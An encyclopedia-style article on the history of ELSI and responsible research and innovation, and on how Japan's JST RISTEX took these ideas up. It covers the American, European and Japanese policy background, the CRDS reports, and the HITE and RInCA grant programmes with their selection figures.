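# JST RISTEX and the adoption of ELSI and responsible research and innovation in Japan

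## American ELSI, European RRI and their arrival in Japan

ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues (or implications) of science and technology, and for research on them. The term originated in the United States in 1990, when the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, began to fund such research. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is the European idea that researchers and the public should shape the aims and course of research together, from an early stage. The European Commission has promoted it since 2011. Japanese officials began to write about ELSI in the 2000s and about RRI in the 2010s. The Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), a public funder, has since built grant programmes around both.

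RISTEX is a unit of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a national research funder. It funds research on social problems such as ageing and loneliness, and on the relation between science and society. Its Japanese name means "social technology research and development centre". RISTEX's own history (2023) begins with the Budapest Declaration of 1999, in which a world conference on science added "science in society and science for society" to the older aim of science for knowledge. The next year, Japan's Science and Technology Agency convened a study group under Hiroyuki Yoshikawa, then president of the Science Council of Japan. The group recommended work on technologies that solve social problems, that join the natural sciences to the humanities and social sciences, or that markets do not readily supply. A research body for this work opened in July 2001, took the name RISTEX in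 2005 and became purely a funder in 2006.

In JST's *科学技術イノベーション政策における社会との関係深化に向けて* (2019), a summary of a report on science policy and society, the Japanese timeline opens with the Kobe earthquake, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and the sodium leak at the Monju reactor, all in 1995. It then lists the 1999 nuclear accident at Tokaimura, followed by the founding of RISTEX. JST does not state that the disasters led to the institute's founding, but the link is plausible, and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute was one of the two organisations that set up RISTEX.

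### The American programme

In 1988, at the press conference on his appointment as director of the Human Genome Project, James Watson announced that the ethical and social implications of genomics needed a special effort and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) should fund it directly. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014), a history of these labels, reports that nobody had expected this. The ELSI programme began with the genome project in 1990 and received 3 to 5% of the project's research budget, which made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics. JST puts the project's total budget at $3 billion, so the ELSI share would be $90 million to $150 million.

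American ELSI research was funded from the same budget as the sequencing but carried out separately by ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, who proposed their own studies, won grants and published the results. JST still considers the arrangement a breakthrough, because a science project had included from the start research that might restrain it. Investigators choose whether to involve the public. In the call for proposals that opened in January 2025, NIH (2025) still described direct engagement with communities as "encouraged, but not required".

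ELSI's practical influence was disputed. Michael Yesley, in a paper that Zwart and colleagues discuss at length, called it "the richest bioethics program in history" and argued that it had no noticeable effect. He complained that its grantees wrote for other academics and that its purpose was to advance genetics, not to assess it. He thought an advisory committee would have done more for policy. Zwart and colleagues find this unfair. They reply that good policy needs research behind it, and that ELSI produced some sharply critical scholarship, such as Lily Kay's study of how molecular genetics became entangled with the militarisation of American science. Kay's work is a fair answer to the charge that ELSI was uncritical, but it does not show that anybody in government or in the genome project acted differently because of an ELSI grant.

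Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and society shape each other, also objected that ELSI kept ethics apart from the science. They argued that it treated ethical, legal and social questions as an addition to the technical work and gave them to outside specialists. Scientists could then carry on as before with a clear conscience, because someone else was looking after the consequences.

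The model nonetheless spread to other fields. The National Nanotechnology Initiative of 2001 included work on social implications, which led to research on environmental, health and safety risks. The BRAIN Initiative in neuroscience, launched in 2013, set up a working group on neuroethics. *ELSIからRRIへの展開から考える科学技術・イノベーションの変革*, a later JST report on the move from ELSI to RRI, recounts that even the military research agency DARPA asked the National Academies for a framework. The academies responded in 2014 with a list of questions to ask about a weapons project: how an adversary might respond, what the technology would do to non-combatants, and who would oversee the ethics of classified research.

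The original genome programme still runs. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH in charge of it, has funded more than 600 ELSI projects in 35 years, according to its *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). The report also says that the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. Members of the working group reported that universities handled research on health disparities very differently because they lacked clear guidance, and that trainees needed help finding jobs outside federal funding. They also urged NHGRI to tell researchers that ELSI work is valued and that money for it remains available, which suggests that people had begun to doubt this.

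The grants look steadier. In May 2026, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed reissuing the institute's calls with only minor changes of wording. Large projects may last up to five years and exploratory ones up to three. Topics range from the design of genomic studies and the use of genomic data in healthcare to people's beliefs about genomics and the institutions involved in it. Researchers would still choose the questions, much as they did in 1990.

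### From ELSA to RRI in Europe

The European Union introduced ELSA, for ethical, legal and social *aspects*, in its fourth Framework Programme, a multi-year research funding programme that began in 1994. "Aspects" replaced "implications" to leave room for studying research while it is still under way, rather than assuming that the science comes first and its consequences follow. Zwart and colleagues, who write as participants in this work, add that the new label let European scholars distance themselves from the criticism that ELSI was too friendly to genomics.

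ELSA grew large in the Netherlands, where the Netherlands Genomics Initiative spent 5% of its budget on it. A Centre for Society and Genomics opened in 2004 with €25 million for research, communication and education, and ran about 50 projects with the initiative's 15 other centres. Ethicists and social scientists again did the work, but they worked close to the laboratories and invited the scientists to comment on drafts of their analyses. They also tried to start while a technology was still being designed.

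Starting early runs into the dilemma named after David Collingridge. A technology is easy to steer at the beginning, when nobody knows what its effects will be, but by the time the effects are plain, it is entrenched and hard to change. Working closely with laboratories created another problem because it gave scientists a say in which questions the ELSA researchers asked. Critics also found the agenda narrow, since ELSA scholars wrote much more about privacy, patient autonomy and health risks than about global justice or what counts as natural.

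From 2011 the European Commission began using the term RRI. Its main advocate was René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, who defined it as "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive". The purpose is to judge whether both the development of an innovation and the products sold as a result are ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society.

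RRI has four dimensions, which JST sets out for Japanese readers:

- *Anticipation*: researchers think through possible good and bad effects at the start of a project.
- *Inclusion*: they bring in the needs, worries and values of people outside the laboratory.
- *Reflexivity*: they examine their own assumptions and aims in an open process and learn from what they find.
- *Responsiveness*: the participants answer one another, and the project changes course as a result.

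The Commission also gave RRI a set of policy themes for Horizon 2020, the Framework Programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. In 2019 JST counted five: public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education. Its later report counted six because it included governance. This changes little, since governance is mostly about how institutions organise the other five. The difference between the themes and the dimensions is more important, because a team can publish openly and balance its membership by gender without asking whether its project is worth doing.

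On paper, RRI differs considerably from the American programme. The research funder, here the Commission, still pays, through a dedicated programme called Science with and for Society and through a requirement across all of Horizon 2020. But the duty now falls on the scientists and engineers themselves, together with firms, officials and citizens. The public is involved before the aims are fixed and can in principle change them, a power that ELSI grants gave nobody.

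In a 2012 interview von Schomberg maintained that ELSA had treated ethics as a constraint, while RRI starts from the question of what good a technology should do. Zwart and colleagues call this a caricature, because ELSA researchers had worked with stakeholders at the design stage for years. They see RRI's real novelty as the far greater weight it gave to industry partners, jobs and competitiveness. They point to the Dutch version, where the funder asked for partnerships with companies and fixed in advance the issues that applicants had to address. Their argument rests on policy texts and calls for proposals, and they make no claim about how RRI projects went in practice.

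RRI came from Brussels as a strategy, and research practice lagged well behind it, as far as anyone has measured. In a survey of researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, only about a quarter said they were familiar with RRI. According to JST's summary of the survey, even those researchers had not properly worked its main elements into their research.

In Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, the Commission dropped the dedicated line for RRI and tried to spread RRI throughout the programme. Applicants must describe their plans for open science and gender equality, and reviewers score those plans. Some RRI researchers thought this diluted RRI and petitioned the Commission in 2020. They wanted every project that claimed to practise RRI to show specific tasks, milestones and a budget for it.

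A larger retreat may follow. Promoting RRI is still a formal objective of Horizon Europe, but it is missing from the objectives in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which covers 2028 to 2034. Von Schomberg and Böschen (2025), in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation*, found nothing close to it among the proposed objectives. They object in particular to a phrase about innovation that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". They write that RRI is about whether a technology deserves acceptance, and that campaigns to promote acceptance tend to provoke resistance. Von Schomberg is defending his own idea here. *Embedding Openness and Responsibility in the Next Framework Programme* (2025), a brief from the same EU-funded project, REINFORCING, is milder. It welcomes the proposed budget of €175 billion,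 the survival of research "missions" on problems such as climate change, and a larger place for the social sciences and humanities. It also describes a debate dominated by competitiveness. Its editors expected negotiations to last into 2027, so RRI could still return to the final text.

### ELSI in Japanese policy

Japan joined the Human Genome Project in 1991 and set aside some money for ELSI-related activities. Most of it went on outreach, in which organisers explained basic genetics and the promise of genome research to the public. A few professional meetings on genetics and society led to nothing lasting. This approach was closer to the deficit model than to what Watson had set up. STS scholars use that term for the belief that people will accept a technology once they have been taught enough about it.

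Another early effort began in 1998, when the Science and Technology Agency started trying out participatory technology assessment, in which lay people deliberate on a technology. Its subjects included gene therapy and the human genome. The northern prefecture of Hokkaido did the same for genetically modified crops. JST records that the practice did not take root. Studies on the wider effects of nanotechnology, carried out at national institutes in the mid-2000s, did not take root either. They relied on temporary grants and the goodwill of individual researchers, and when the money ended, the know-how and contacts were hard to keep. Lawmakers had more success with hard limits. In 2000 they banned the transfer of cloned human embryos into the womb, and Japan also adopted national principles for human genome research that year, according to JST's *科学技術と社会*, an overview of science and society.

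Japan's first big state project with its own ELSI body was a programme in personalised medicine that began in 2003. Its working group became a standing ELSI committee in September 2004. The government first applied the term to science and technology in general that same year, in its White Paper on the subject. An American nanotechnology project from the year before, which had ELSI components, seems to have prompted this more than the end of the Human Genome Project did. By then, Japan was borrowing ELSI as a general tool of technology policy rather than one specific to genetics.

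From there ELSI moved into the Basic Plans, the five-year plans for Japanese science policy that the government has issued since 1996 under the Science and Technology Basic Law of 1995. The first plan covered harmony between science and society and raising public understanding. The second, for 2001 to 2005, covered bioethics and the ethics of researchers. ELSI had its own section in each of the next three.

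| Plan | Fiscal years | Place of ELSI |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 2006–2010 | A short section on taking responsibility for ELSI, under the aim of science that the public supports |
| Fourth | 2011–2015 | A longer section, with the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example and a promise of support through research funding |
| Fifth | 2016–2020 | A section within a chapter on "co-creative" science, technology and innovation |
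| Sixth | 2021–2025 | No section, but several explicit references |
| Seventh | 2026–2030 | Not in any of the titles of the six pillars |

The government's purpose in addressing ELSI hardly changed between the third and fifth plans. In the third, it treated ELSI as problems to resolve so that the public would support science, and in the fifth it still hoped that ELSI research would help society accept regenerative medicine and artificial intelligence. Japanese STS scholars have criticised that framing.

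An advisory body of Japan's economy ministry used the phrase "responsible innovation" in a 2007 report. In 2015 a science ministry committee preparing the fifth plan used the full term "responsible research and innovation" and called on everyone in Japanese research to pursue it through dialogue and collaboration with society. The finished plan used the heading "co-creation", meaning joint work by researchers, companies, officials and citizens. JST regards "co-creation" as the Japanese name for ELSI and RRI together, and judged in 2019 that efforts under that heading had been insufficient.

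In June 2020 parliament passed what JST (2025) describes as the first full revision of the Basic Law in 25 years. The revised law, renamed the Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Law, took effect in April 2021. Lawmakers added innovation to its scope and removed a parenthesis that had excluded the humanities, a term officials had understood to include the social sciences. Until then the state had no duty under this law to promote the disciplines that produce most ELSI research.

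In the sixth plan, the first under the revised law, the government gave these disciplines the task of working with the natural sciences to produce "comprehensive knowledge" (*sōgōchi*) about social problems. Hishiyama (2022), in *Expansion of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications in Science and Technology Policy*, sees an affinity between comprehensive knowledge and ELSI, which is already a main subject for scholars in those fields. JST quotes four passages of the plan that bear on ELSI. In one, the government promised more money from fiscal 2021 for research that combines the disciplines, and gave as an example citizen participation in ELSI work from the earliest stage of a project. Early engagement and citizen participation are features of RRI, though the plan still uses the term ELSI. In another passage, the government wrote of the issues that arise when society puts a new technology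 to use, which reflects the older American view that science comes first and its implications follow. The plan's drafters evidently saw no need to separate ELSI from RRI, although JST's policy think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), has drawn a firm line between them.

RISTEX presents ELSI and RRI as stages in one continuous history. In the 2025 call for its ELSI programme, JST describes RRI as growing out of American ELSI and also drawing on European traditions of public participation. The timeline in JST's briefing for applicants, *科学技術の倫理的･法制度的･社会的課題（ELSI）への包括的実践研究開発プログラム* (2025), runs from ELSI in the 1990s through RRI, which it connects with Europe's mad cow disease crisis, to co-creation and comprehensive knowledge in Japan. Zwart and colleagues give a less tidy account, in which funders impose each new label from above and researchers adapt to stay eligible.

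The cabinet adopted the seventh plan on 27 March 2026. Japan's Cabinet Office lists its six pillars as the revival of science as a base of knowledge, a strategic choice of technologies, closer ties between science and national security, an ecosystem for innovation, science diplomacy, and reform of governance. None of these titles mentions ELSI, but that proves little by itself, because the sixth plan had no ELSI heading either and still promised funding. The priorities have still clearly changed. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026) that a Basic Plan promotes research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, for the first time. The target for public and private investment over the five years rises from 120 trillion to 180 trillion yen.

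Dual use is a standard ELSI topic that Japanese scientists have been slow to take up. In late 2017, the sociologist Ryuma Shineha searched the websites of 133 Japanese societies in basic biology for mentions of ELSI or RRI. More than half mentioned the social responsibility of researchers, but according to the results that JST reprints, none mentioned dual use. Tadashi Kobayashi, then the director of RISTEX, put dual use at the top of a list of recent cases in *科学技術・イノベーションと社会*, a talk to engineers on innovation and society (Kobayashi, 2024). His examples were autonomous weapons that kill without a human order and genetic changes to make soldiers fearless. He asked the engineers whether society agrees with what researchers believe is good for it.

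## Reports that defined ELSI and RRI for Japanese policy

Scholars described RRI in Japanese before the science ministry's advisers took up the full term in 2015. In an early account, *Responsible Research and Innovation*, the science policy researcher Go Yoshizawa (2013) argued that ELSI research was already merging with work on biosecurity and with technology assessment, in which analysts forecast a technology's effects to help governments make decisions. In this account, RRI added a concern with the purposes of research. Scientists could insist on freedom of research only if they could respond to society, and their institutions had to share the responsibility.

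The article's subtitle is "Beyond ELSI", but Yoshizawa saw the task of both ELSI and RRI as helping scientists work with other groups. JST later cited the article for its history of RRI. The United States set up technology assessment in 1972, and European countries followed in the 1980s. Assessors then began to put citizens on their panels, and RRI grew out of that practice.

Yuko Fujigaki, an STS scholar at the University of Tokyo, compared RRI with an older Japanese debate about the social responsibility of scientists. That debate centred on the atomic bomb and the Pugwash conferences, where physicists discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. In the final report on the study, Fujigaki (2023) drew four main contrasts between the two.

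| | Older debate | RRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Individual scientists, because of their role | Everyone involved, and the system in which they work |
| Main concern | Whether scientists foresaw and intended the results of past work | How to prepare for the future |
| Who can judge the dangers | Scientists, who know them best | Many groups, because effects can go beyond what scientists predict |
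| Place of citizens | Outside established science, as its opposite | Inside established science |

Fujigaki (2019), in *From ELSI to RRI*, described the change more bluntly, as a move from accusing scientists to thinking together. She presented this at a symposium for Moonshot, a large government programme of high-risk research with goals for 2050. In her example, nuclear power, RRI would mean public scrutiny, two-way communication instead of seeking acceptance, and new institutions with room for whistleblowers.

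Fujigaki had assumed that people everywhere think first of physicists when they discuss scientists' responsibility. Joint work with the University of Edinburgh suggested that this was largely a Japanese habit. She traces it to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and to Hideki Yukawa's Nobel Prize soon after the war, which made the physicist the popular image of a scientist. Germans think of Fritz Haber and chemical weapons, while the British debate also covers the life sciences and science education. RRI developed in Europe, she argues, because neighbouring countries with different views on nuclear power and genetically modified crops had to live together. She warns that Japanese researchers who know only the debate about physicists' responsibility will have difficulty in joint European projects on AI and robots. Her warning is plausible, but she derives it from the concepts and gives no example of a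 project that failed this way.

A series of research misconduct scandals has further narrowed the Japanese debate, which has focused more on how scientists should police one another than on how they should respond to the public. At the University of Tokyo, research ethics seminars used to consist mainly of warnings against fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fujigaki, who headed the university's research ethics office, writes in *総合大学におけるRRI（Responsible Research & Innovation）とELSIの取り組み* that the university now holds 40 seminars a year that include RRI and ELSI.

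### The 2019 report on co-creation

In two reports, CRDS turned these ideas into advice for government. CRDS is another unit of JST, like RISTEX. It studies science policy and makes proposals to ministries and funders, from what JST describes as a neutral position.

In October 2019 a science ministry committee described the first five Basic Plans as moving steadily from public understanding to dialogue and participation in policymaking, and then to co-creation.

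CRDS published its first report on the subject the next month. It used the fifth plan's phrase, "co-creative science, technology and innovation", for ELSI and RRI together. Since Japan's earlier trials of participatory assessment and studies of nanotechnology had lapsed, CRDS wanted lasting organisations and routine funding. It also argued that Japan's competitiveness was at stake, along with its influence over international rules and standards. JST grouped the recommendations under three headings:

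- *Research programmes.* Government and funders should spend a fixed share of the research budget on ELSI and RRI wherever they expect a large effect on society. They should write ELSI topics into programme plans, start at the planning stage and leave enough time for the findings to change the research.
- *Skills and institutions.* Japan needs stronger think tanks and assessment bodies, and organisations that can run discussions among many groups. Universities should train people for this work, and the trainees need careers to go into.
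- *Responsibility.* Ministries and funders should each put a department in charge and check what the work achieves. The people involved should build their own networks to compare methods and problems.

The fixed share resembles the American genome programme's, although CRDS's summary gave no percentage. CRDS repeated the recommendation in its next report. It also reviewed Japanese programmes there and described none with a fixed share, but the review was selective, so one may exist.

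The programmes that CRDS did describe use other means. Moonshot has an ELSI subcommittee that advises the programme directors, who then have each project examine its own issues. One project, on avatars that people control remotely, set up a study group that met five times between June 2021 and February 2022. The group discussed subjects including intellectual property in shared skills and the legal liability of a person with several "bodies". Another JST programme, COI-NEXT, requires applicants to discuss with residents and others what the problem is, which technology is needed and what new problems that technology might cause. Both programmes follow CRDS's advice to build ELSI into research plans, but CRDS does not record how much money came with the requirement.

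### The line between ELSI and RRI

In 2019 CRDS defined ELSI and RRI separately but made the same recommendations for both. JST's report for fiscal 2021, published in March 2022, distinguished them by their starting points. ELSI starts from a technology and concerns how to solve the problems it has caused, while RRI starts from the society people want and works backwards to what better research and innovation would be.

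CRDS cited Zwart and colleagues for this difference in outlook. They are an awkward source, because they had called a similar contrast a caricature and said that what was new about RRI was its emphasis on industry. CRDS partly agrees with them, since it says that RRI gives more prominence to partnerships with companies, technical standards, and "privacy by design", in which engineers build privacy into a product from the start.

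A dispute over cameras at Osaka Station illustrates the distinction. In 2014 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research body, planned to install about 90 cameras in the station complex to analyse how people moved. According to JST, the plan met the legal requirements because NICT would process the footage so that nobody could be identified from it. Citizens' groups still protested. NICT eventually ran the trial at night, in an area closed to the public, with extras who had consented in writing.

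Someone asking the ELSI question takes the cameras as given. NICT had dealt with the legal issues, so the remaining problems were ethical (filming passers-by without their consent) and social (distrust). Possible solutions include clear notices, a camera-free route through the station and outside checks on the data.

Someone who asks the RRI question starts with what kind of station people want. Passengers might want less crowding, a quick way out after an earthquake and the freedom to cross a public space without being watched. Cameras could help with the first two but threaten the third. NICT might then have studied whether counts from the ticket gates were good enough, and the camera trial might never have gone ahead.

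ELSI and RRI are harder to tell apart as activities, because the same activity can be either one depending on how much power the participants have. CRDS suggested that NICT could have held a workshop with citizens before the trial or run the trial jointly with a citizens' group. A workshop on how to make the cameras acceptable would be ELSI, but it would be RRI if the participants could replace the cameras or cancel the trial.

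CRDS conceded much of this. It presented the distinction as rough, accepted that the practices overlap a great deal, and used the joint label "ELSI/RRI" through most of the report. The distinction is useful for judging a project's purpose but poor for sorting projects into two groups.

### The guide for natural scientists

The Osaka case comes from a guide to ELSI that CRDS published in June 2021, mainly for natural scientists in the Moonshot programme. Three staff members worked on both the guide and the report that followed nine months later. In the guide they described ELSI as early, collaborative work that gives research a better direction, which is close to what they then called RRI.

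CRDS told scientists that ELSI was the "steering wheel" of research and not the brake, because it recognized that many of them associated ELSI with reviews, compliance, training and outreach, all of which meant extra work. Fujigaki's 2019 slides on a private foundation's grants similarly describe ELSI as an obstacle in biology, but as something people in AI needed in order to compete.

The CRDS report mainly argued that addressing ELSI protects the freedom of research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists drew up their own guidelines for genetic engineering, and CRDS credited such initiatives with winning public trust and preserving scientists' autonomy. In Japan, by contrast, public concern about safety and the environment disrupted field trials of genetically modified crops. CRDS argued that technical reassurance could not solve this, because farmers and shops stood to lose money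 even if the crops were safe.

In the later report, CRDS added a 1968 heart transplant at Sapporo Medical University. The patient died 83 days later and the surgeon faced a criminal complaint. Prosecutors did not bring charges, but transplants from brain-dead donors stopped in Japan for about 30 years, until a law was passed in 1997. CRDS blames the lack of legislation and public debate beforehand.

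The guide also includes some evidence that scientists and the public worry about different things. The Japanese Society for Regenerative Medicine surveyed its members and a panel of ordinary people. The public cared most about what would happen if something went wrong and who would be responsible. They gave low priority to what interested the researchers, which was the need for the treatments and their scientific validity. Even people who generally liked regenerative medicine strongly disliked the idea of chimeric animals, which contain cells from more than one species. CRDS concluded that more information would not close the gap, which is an argument against the deficit model.

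These cases support early discussion, but they do not show that it gives scientists more freedom. A public that is involved from the start may ask them to stop their research. Because its audience distrusted ELSI, CRDS had good reason to stress the benefits, but it said little about this possibility.

### Later discussion of the concepts

The CRDS reports became standard references. Slides on the website of AMED, Japan's medical research funder, quote the fiscal 2021 definition of RRI, and JST cites the 2019 report in a document on RISTEX's ELSI programme.

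The discussion also spread beyond STS. In 2022 the journal that had carried Yoshizawa's article published a special issue with seven articles on ELSI and RRI. *The Present and Future of Studies and Practices on Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* (Shineha 2022), which introduced the issue, drew attention to contributions from working scientists and engineers and to joint research with companies. CRDS gives the example of Mercari, an online marketplace whose research arm worked with Osaka University's ELSI centre on ethics guidelines for its own research and development.

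Takuto Enomoto, a researcher at the same centre, tried to clarify the terminology in *Engineering the Concepts of ELSI and RRI* (2025). Enomoto finds three meanings of "ELSI" in use: the issues themselves, any activity that deals with them, and the particular American and European programmes of the 1990s and 2000s. People who call ELSI outdated usually mean those programmes, but the issues themselves remain.

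Enomoto then defines RRI as work on ELSI issues with certain attitudes, A, and a focus on certain targets, T. For the European Union, A stands for the four dimensions of RRI, which include anticipation, and T for the five policy themes, which include open access. A project must have all the attitudes but can concentrate on any of the targets. Other countries can fill in A and T differently. If both are empty, RRI is the same as ELSI activity in general. By this definition, RRI is narrower than ELSI, although scholars often describe it as broader.

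The formula clears up a lot of confusion, but it has no separate place for the aim of the research, which CRDS considered central to RRI. It is also very permissive, because if each country can choose its own attitudes and targets, it is difficult to show that any of them has fallen short. Japan's 2020 strategy for quantum technology mentions neither ELSI nor RRI, unlike the national strategies for AI and biotechnology. Enomoto argues that it can still count as RRI because the government approached the issues with particular attitudes and values, but does not quote the passages that would support this reading.

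### The role of humanities scholars

In the fiscal 2021 report, CRDS worried that scholars from the humanities and social sciences contributed little to joint projects. Many had no experience of teamwork, so they only raised objections, or their colleagues thought they did. Others gave up criticism and approved whatever the engineers wanted, which critics call "ELSIfication". Some ended up doing publicity for the project. Funders increasingly ask applicants to describe their ELSI work, but CRDS found that the resulting collaboration often existed only on paper.

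CRDS attributes this to working conditions as well as personal failings. Junior scholars often work on fixed-term contracts inside large science projects, where giving honest criticism can end their careers. CRDS recommends that scholars and scientists work together every day and openly discuss where their goals differ. It describes a robotics laboratory that took on a philosopher. The collaboration started slowly because the engineers wanted to solve problems, while the philosopher was content to think about them. In time the philosopher helped the team design experiments that avoided likely ethical objections. Such contributions can take years to become visible, longer than many project contracts last.

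The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2023) accepts these worries but adds that problems blamed on technology, such as algorithmic discrimination, often existed in society beforehand. Kureha doubts that ELSI and RRI can deal with such problems, because both rely on values that people already accept. The Moonshot avatar programme, for instance, promised to develop its technology with regard for "social conventions". Kureha objects that philosophers are supposed to question conventions, and proposes robots that would do this. One idea is a robot that criticises the Japanese habit of apologising for things that are not one's fault by refusing to do it.

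Kureha's objection also applies to the CRDS definition of RRI. The avatar programme starts from a desired society in which, by 2050, people are free from the limits of body, brain, space and time. It would meet that part of the definition even if nobody outside government and research had helped to choose the goal.

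## How RISTEX funds ELSI research

Since 2016 RISTEX has funded ELSI research through two large programmes. The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE), which ran from fiscal 2016 to 2023, dealt with AI, robots and other information technology. Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA) began in fiscal 2020 and is open to research on any emerging technology.

### HITE

RISTEX planned HITE in 2015, during the AI boom that followed the success of deep learning. Its staff interviewed 72 experts and found that they described the new technologies and their risks in very different ways. According to JST, RISTEX concluded that experts alone could not define the problems, and that other people should help to do so while the technology was still being developed.

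HITE's goal was a society in which people and information technology have *najimi*, the ease that comes from being used to each other. Jiro Kokuryo, the Keio University professor who directed the programme, left the word undefined and had each applicant explain what it would mean. HITE also aimed to create a "co-evolution platform", a lasting arrangement for spotting a technology's social effects early and telling its developers about them.

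RISTEX committed 787 million yen in direct costs, which exclude overheads, to 24 projects and 10 short planning studies, many of them on AI. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, led a project on legal personhood for AI. The philosopher Kazuya Matsuura worked on responsibility for what autonomous machines do, and the economist Isamu Yamamoto worked on how people and new technology would divide tasks at work. RISTEX and British funders chose the last six projects together at a panel in London. These included projects on emotion-reading AI in cities and the effect of AI on unpaid housework.

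In a mid-term report that JST published in 2019, RISTEX's evaluation committee of outside experts viewed the projects more favorably than the goal, which it called abstract. The committee also found that too few outside groups were involved, and it urged RISTEX to consider similar steady funding for other technologies, such as gene editing. RInCA, which started in 2020, provides roughly this kind of funding.

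HITE ended with prototypes of parts of its platform but no way to sustain them. The committee for JST's 2024 final evaluation wrote that HITE's goal had never been specific enough to judge whether it had been met. The programme made its last call for proposals in 2019, so it funded no project aimed at generative AI.

HITE created working relationships that outlasted it. Two large research programmes, one of them Moonshot, asked HITE for help with social questions, and lawyers and philosophers from separate projects worked together on compensation for damage caused by AI. HITE also reached the public through booklets, manga and an exhibition, which JST says drew a larger audience than expected.

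### How a RInCA grant works

Kaori Karasawa, a social psychologist at the University of Tokyo, has directed RInCA from the start. RISTEX launched it without an end date and decided only in 2022 that it would close in fiscal 2028.

Each grant begins with an annual call, which includes a keyword map to give applicants ideas. The map lists new technologies in each field beside the ethical, legal and social issues they might raise. RISTEX staff based it on the CRDS reports and revise it as topics change. They added dual use in 2021, then dropped 5G and added the metaverse in 2022. In 2020 the science ministry asked for work on COVID-19, and RISTEX gave it priority. It has not favoured any field since, because Karasawa's team feared that doing so would discourage people with other ideas, as JST explains in RInCA's self-report for its 2023 evaluation.

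RISTEX looks for three kinds of result: practical measures for dealing with ELSI, methods for co-creation, and studies of past cases such as epidemics or the Fukushima accident. In the first year, many applicants who proposed only methods focused on science communication techniques. From 2021, RISTEX told applicants to combine methods with practical measures for a particular technology.

Applicants who pass a document review go on to an interview. Some then receive funding for a planning study instead of a full project. They get a few million yen for half a year to narrow down the issues and find partners, and in principle must then apply for a full project in the next call. The studies worked well as preparation, since five of the six projects chosen in 2022 had started as planning studies. Karasawa's team worried that this would discourage people from applying for a project directly, and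 some advisers thought that half a year was too short for them to help much. RISTEX has funded no planning studies since 2022.

A full project usually lasts about three and a half years. Before it starts, Karasawa interviews the leader and explains that the project is commissioned research under contract, unlike Japan's ordinary research grants, where scholars follow their own ideas. The director can change a project's budget, reorganise it, merge it with another or close it. After the interview, the team writes its research plan to address the concerns raised during selection.

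Two advisers follow each project. RInCA's advisers have included a philosopher, a lawyer, an AI researcher, the head of the National Defense Medical College and a director of a research laboratory at Japan Tobacco. After each visit to the team, in person or online, they report to Karasawa on any problems and on whether the plan should change. At the end the director, who also selects and steers the projects, issues a final evaluation. Ryuma Shineha, the sociologist who surveyed the biology societies, led a project on assessing new technologies. In the final evaluation, which JST published in May 2024, Karasawa judged that the project had achieved "sufficient results".

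### Budget and selection figures

RISTEX received 150 applications in the first three years. It funded 17 projects and 22 planning studies, according to figures from JST.

| Fiscal year | Applications for projects | Projects funded | Applications for planning studies | Planning studies funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35 | 6 | 33 | 12 |
| 2021 | 29 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2022 | 24 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
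| Total | 88 | 17 | 62 | 22 |

Eight of the 22 planning studies went to people who had applied for a full project. Direct costs came to about 729 million yen, of which 650 million was for projects, an average of about 38 million each.

The programme has since become smaller. Karasawa lists three new projects for 2023, three for 2024 and two for 2025, for a total of 25. In August 2026 the list showed none for that fiscal year, but RISTEX may not have announced its selections yet, since in 2025 it planned to do so in late September. The maximum grant has also fallen, from about 15 million yen a year in 2022 to 12 million in the latest rules, RISTEX's *"Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility" (RInCA) Call for R&D Proposals* (2025), which set a minimum of 6 million.

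Only a few RInCA grants have been mainly about AI:

- Shigeru Taguchi, a philosopher at Hokkaido University, had a planning study in 2020 on how to debate "artificial agents". These are robots, AI systems or lab-grown brain tissue that people may one day treat as having a mind of their own.
- Makoto Usami of Kyoto University led a project from 2021 to 2025 in which legal philosophers and engineers studied how AI affects personal autonomy and what relationship people should have with it. They also planned a code of conduct for developers.
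- Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University who had earlier led a HITE project, has studied close relationships between people and robots that live with them since 2023.

Another project is on automated driving, and AI plays some part in others, such as those on smart cities and the use of pupils' data in schools. No project on the list has generative AI in its title, although RISTEX gave it as an example of a suitable topic in the 2025 call.

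### The "fundamental questions"

RISTEX expects every team to keep asking why its technology is needed and what values it should serve, and to put the answers into words. It calls these the fundamental questions and describes the exercise as the foundation of the programme. A small group led by Noburu Notomi, a philosopher at the University of Tokyo, supports the work. Each team fills in a sheet and then discusses it in an interview. JST reproduces the sheet, which includes these questions:

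- What future society does the project have in view? Why is it desirable, and could a different one be desirable too?
- If the project led to a dystopia, what would it look like?
- What in these answers is specific to Japan, and does any of it hold for the rest of the world?
- What question would the team put to the public, in about three lines that a high school student could understand?

RISTEX published a chart of the issues that came up in the interviews. The chart was meant partly to start discussions with the public, but by August 2023 nobody had used it for that.

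The question about Japan reflects one of RInCA's main rules. In the 2025 call, Karasawa tells applicants to confront Japanese problems directly and warns them against "merely borrowing/applying" foreign theories and cases, especially European and American ones, because the conflicts a technology causes depend on a country's history, institutions and customs. Karasawa also warns against stereotypes of Japan and wants teams to use evidence to work out what is peculiar to the country and what is general. A proposal earns extra credit if it could make a Japanese case valuable internationally.

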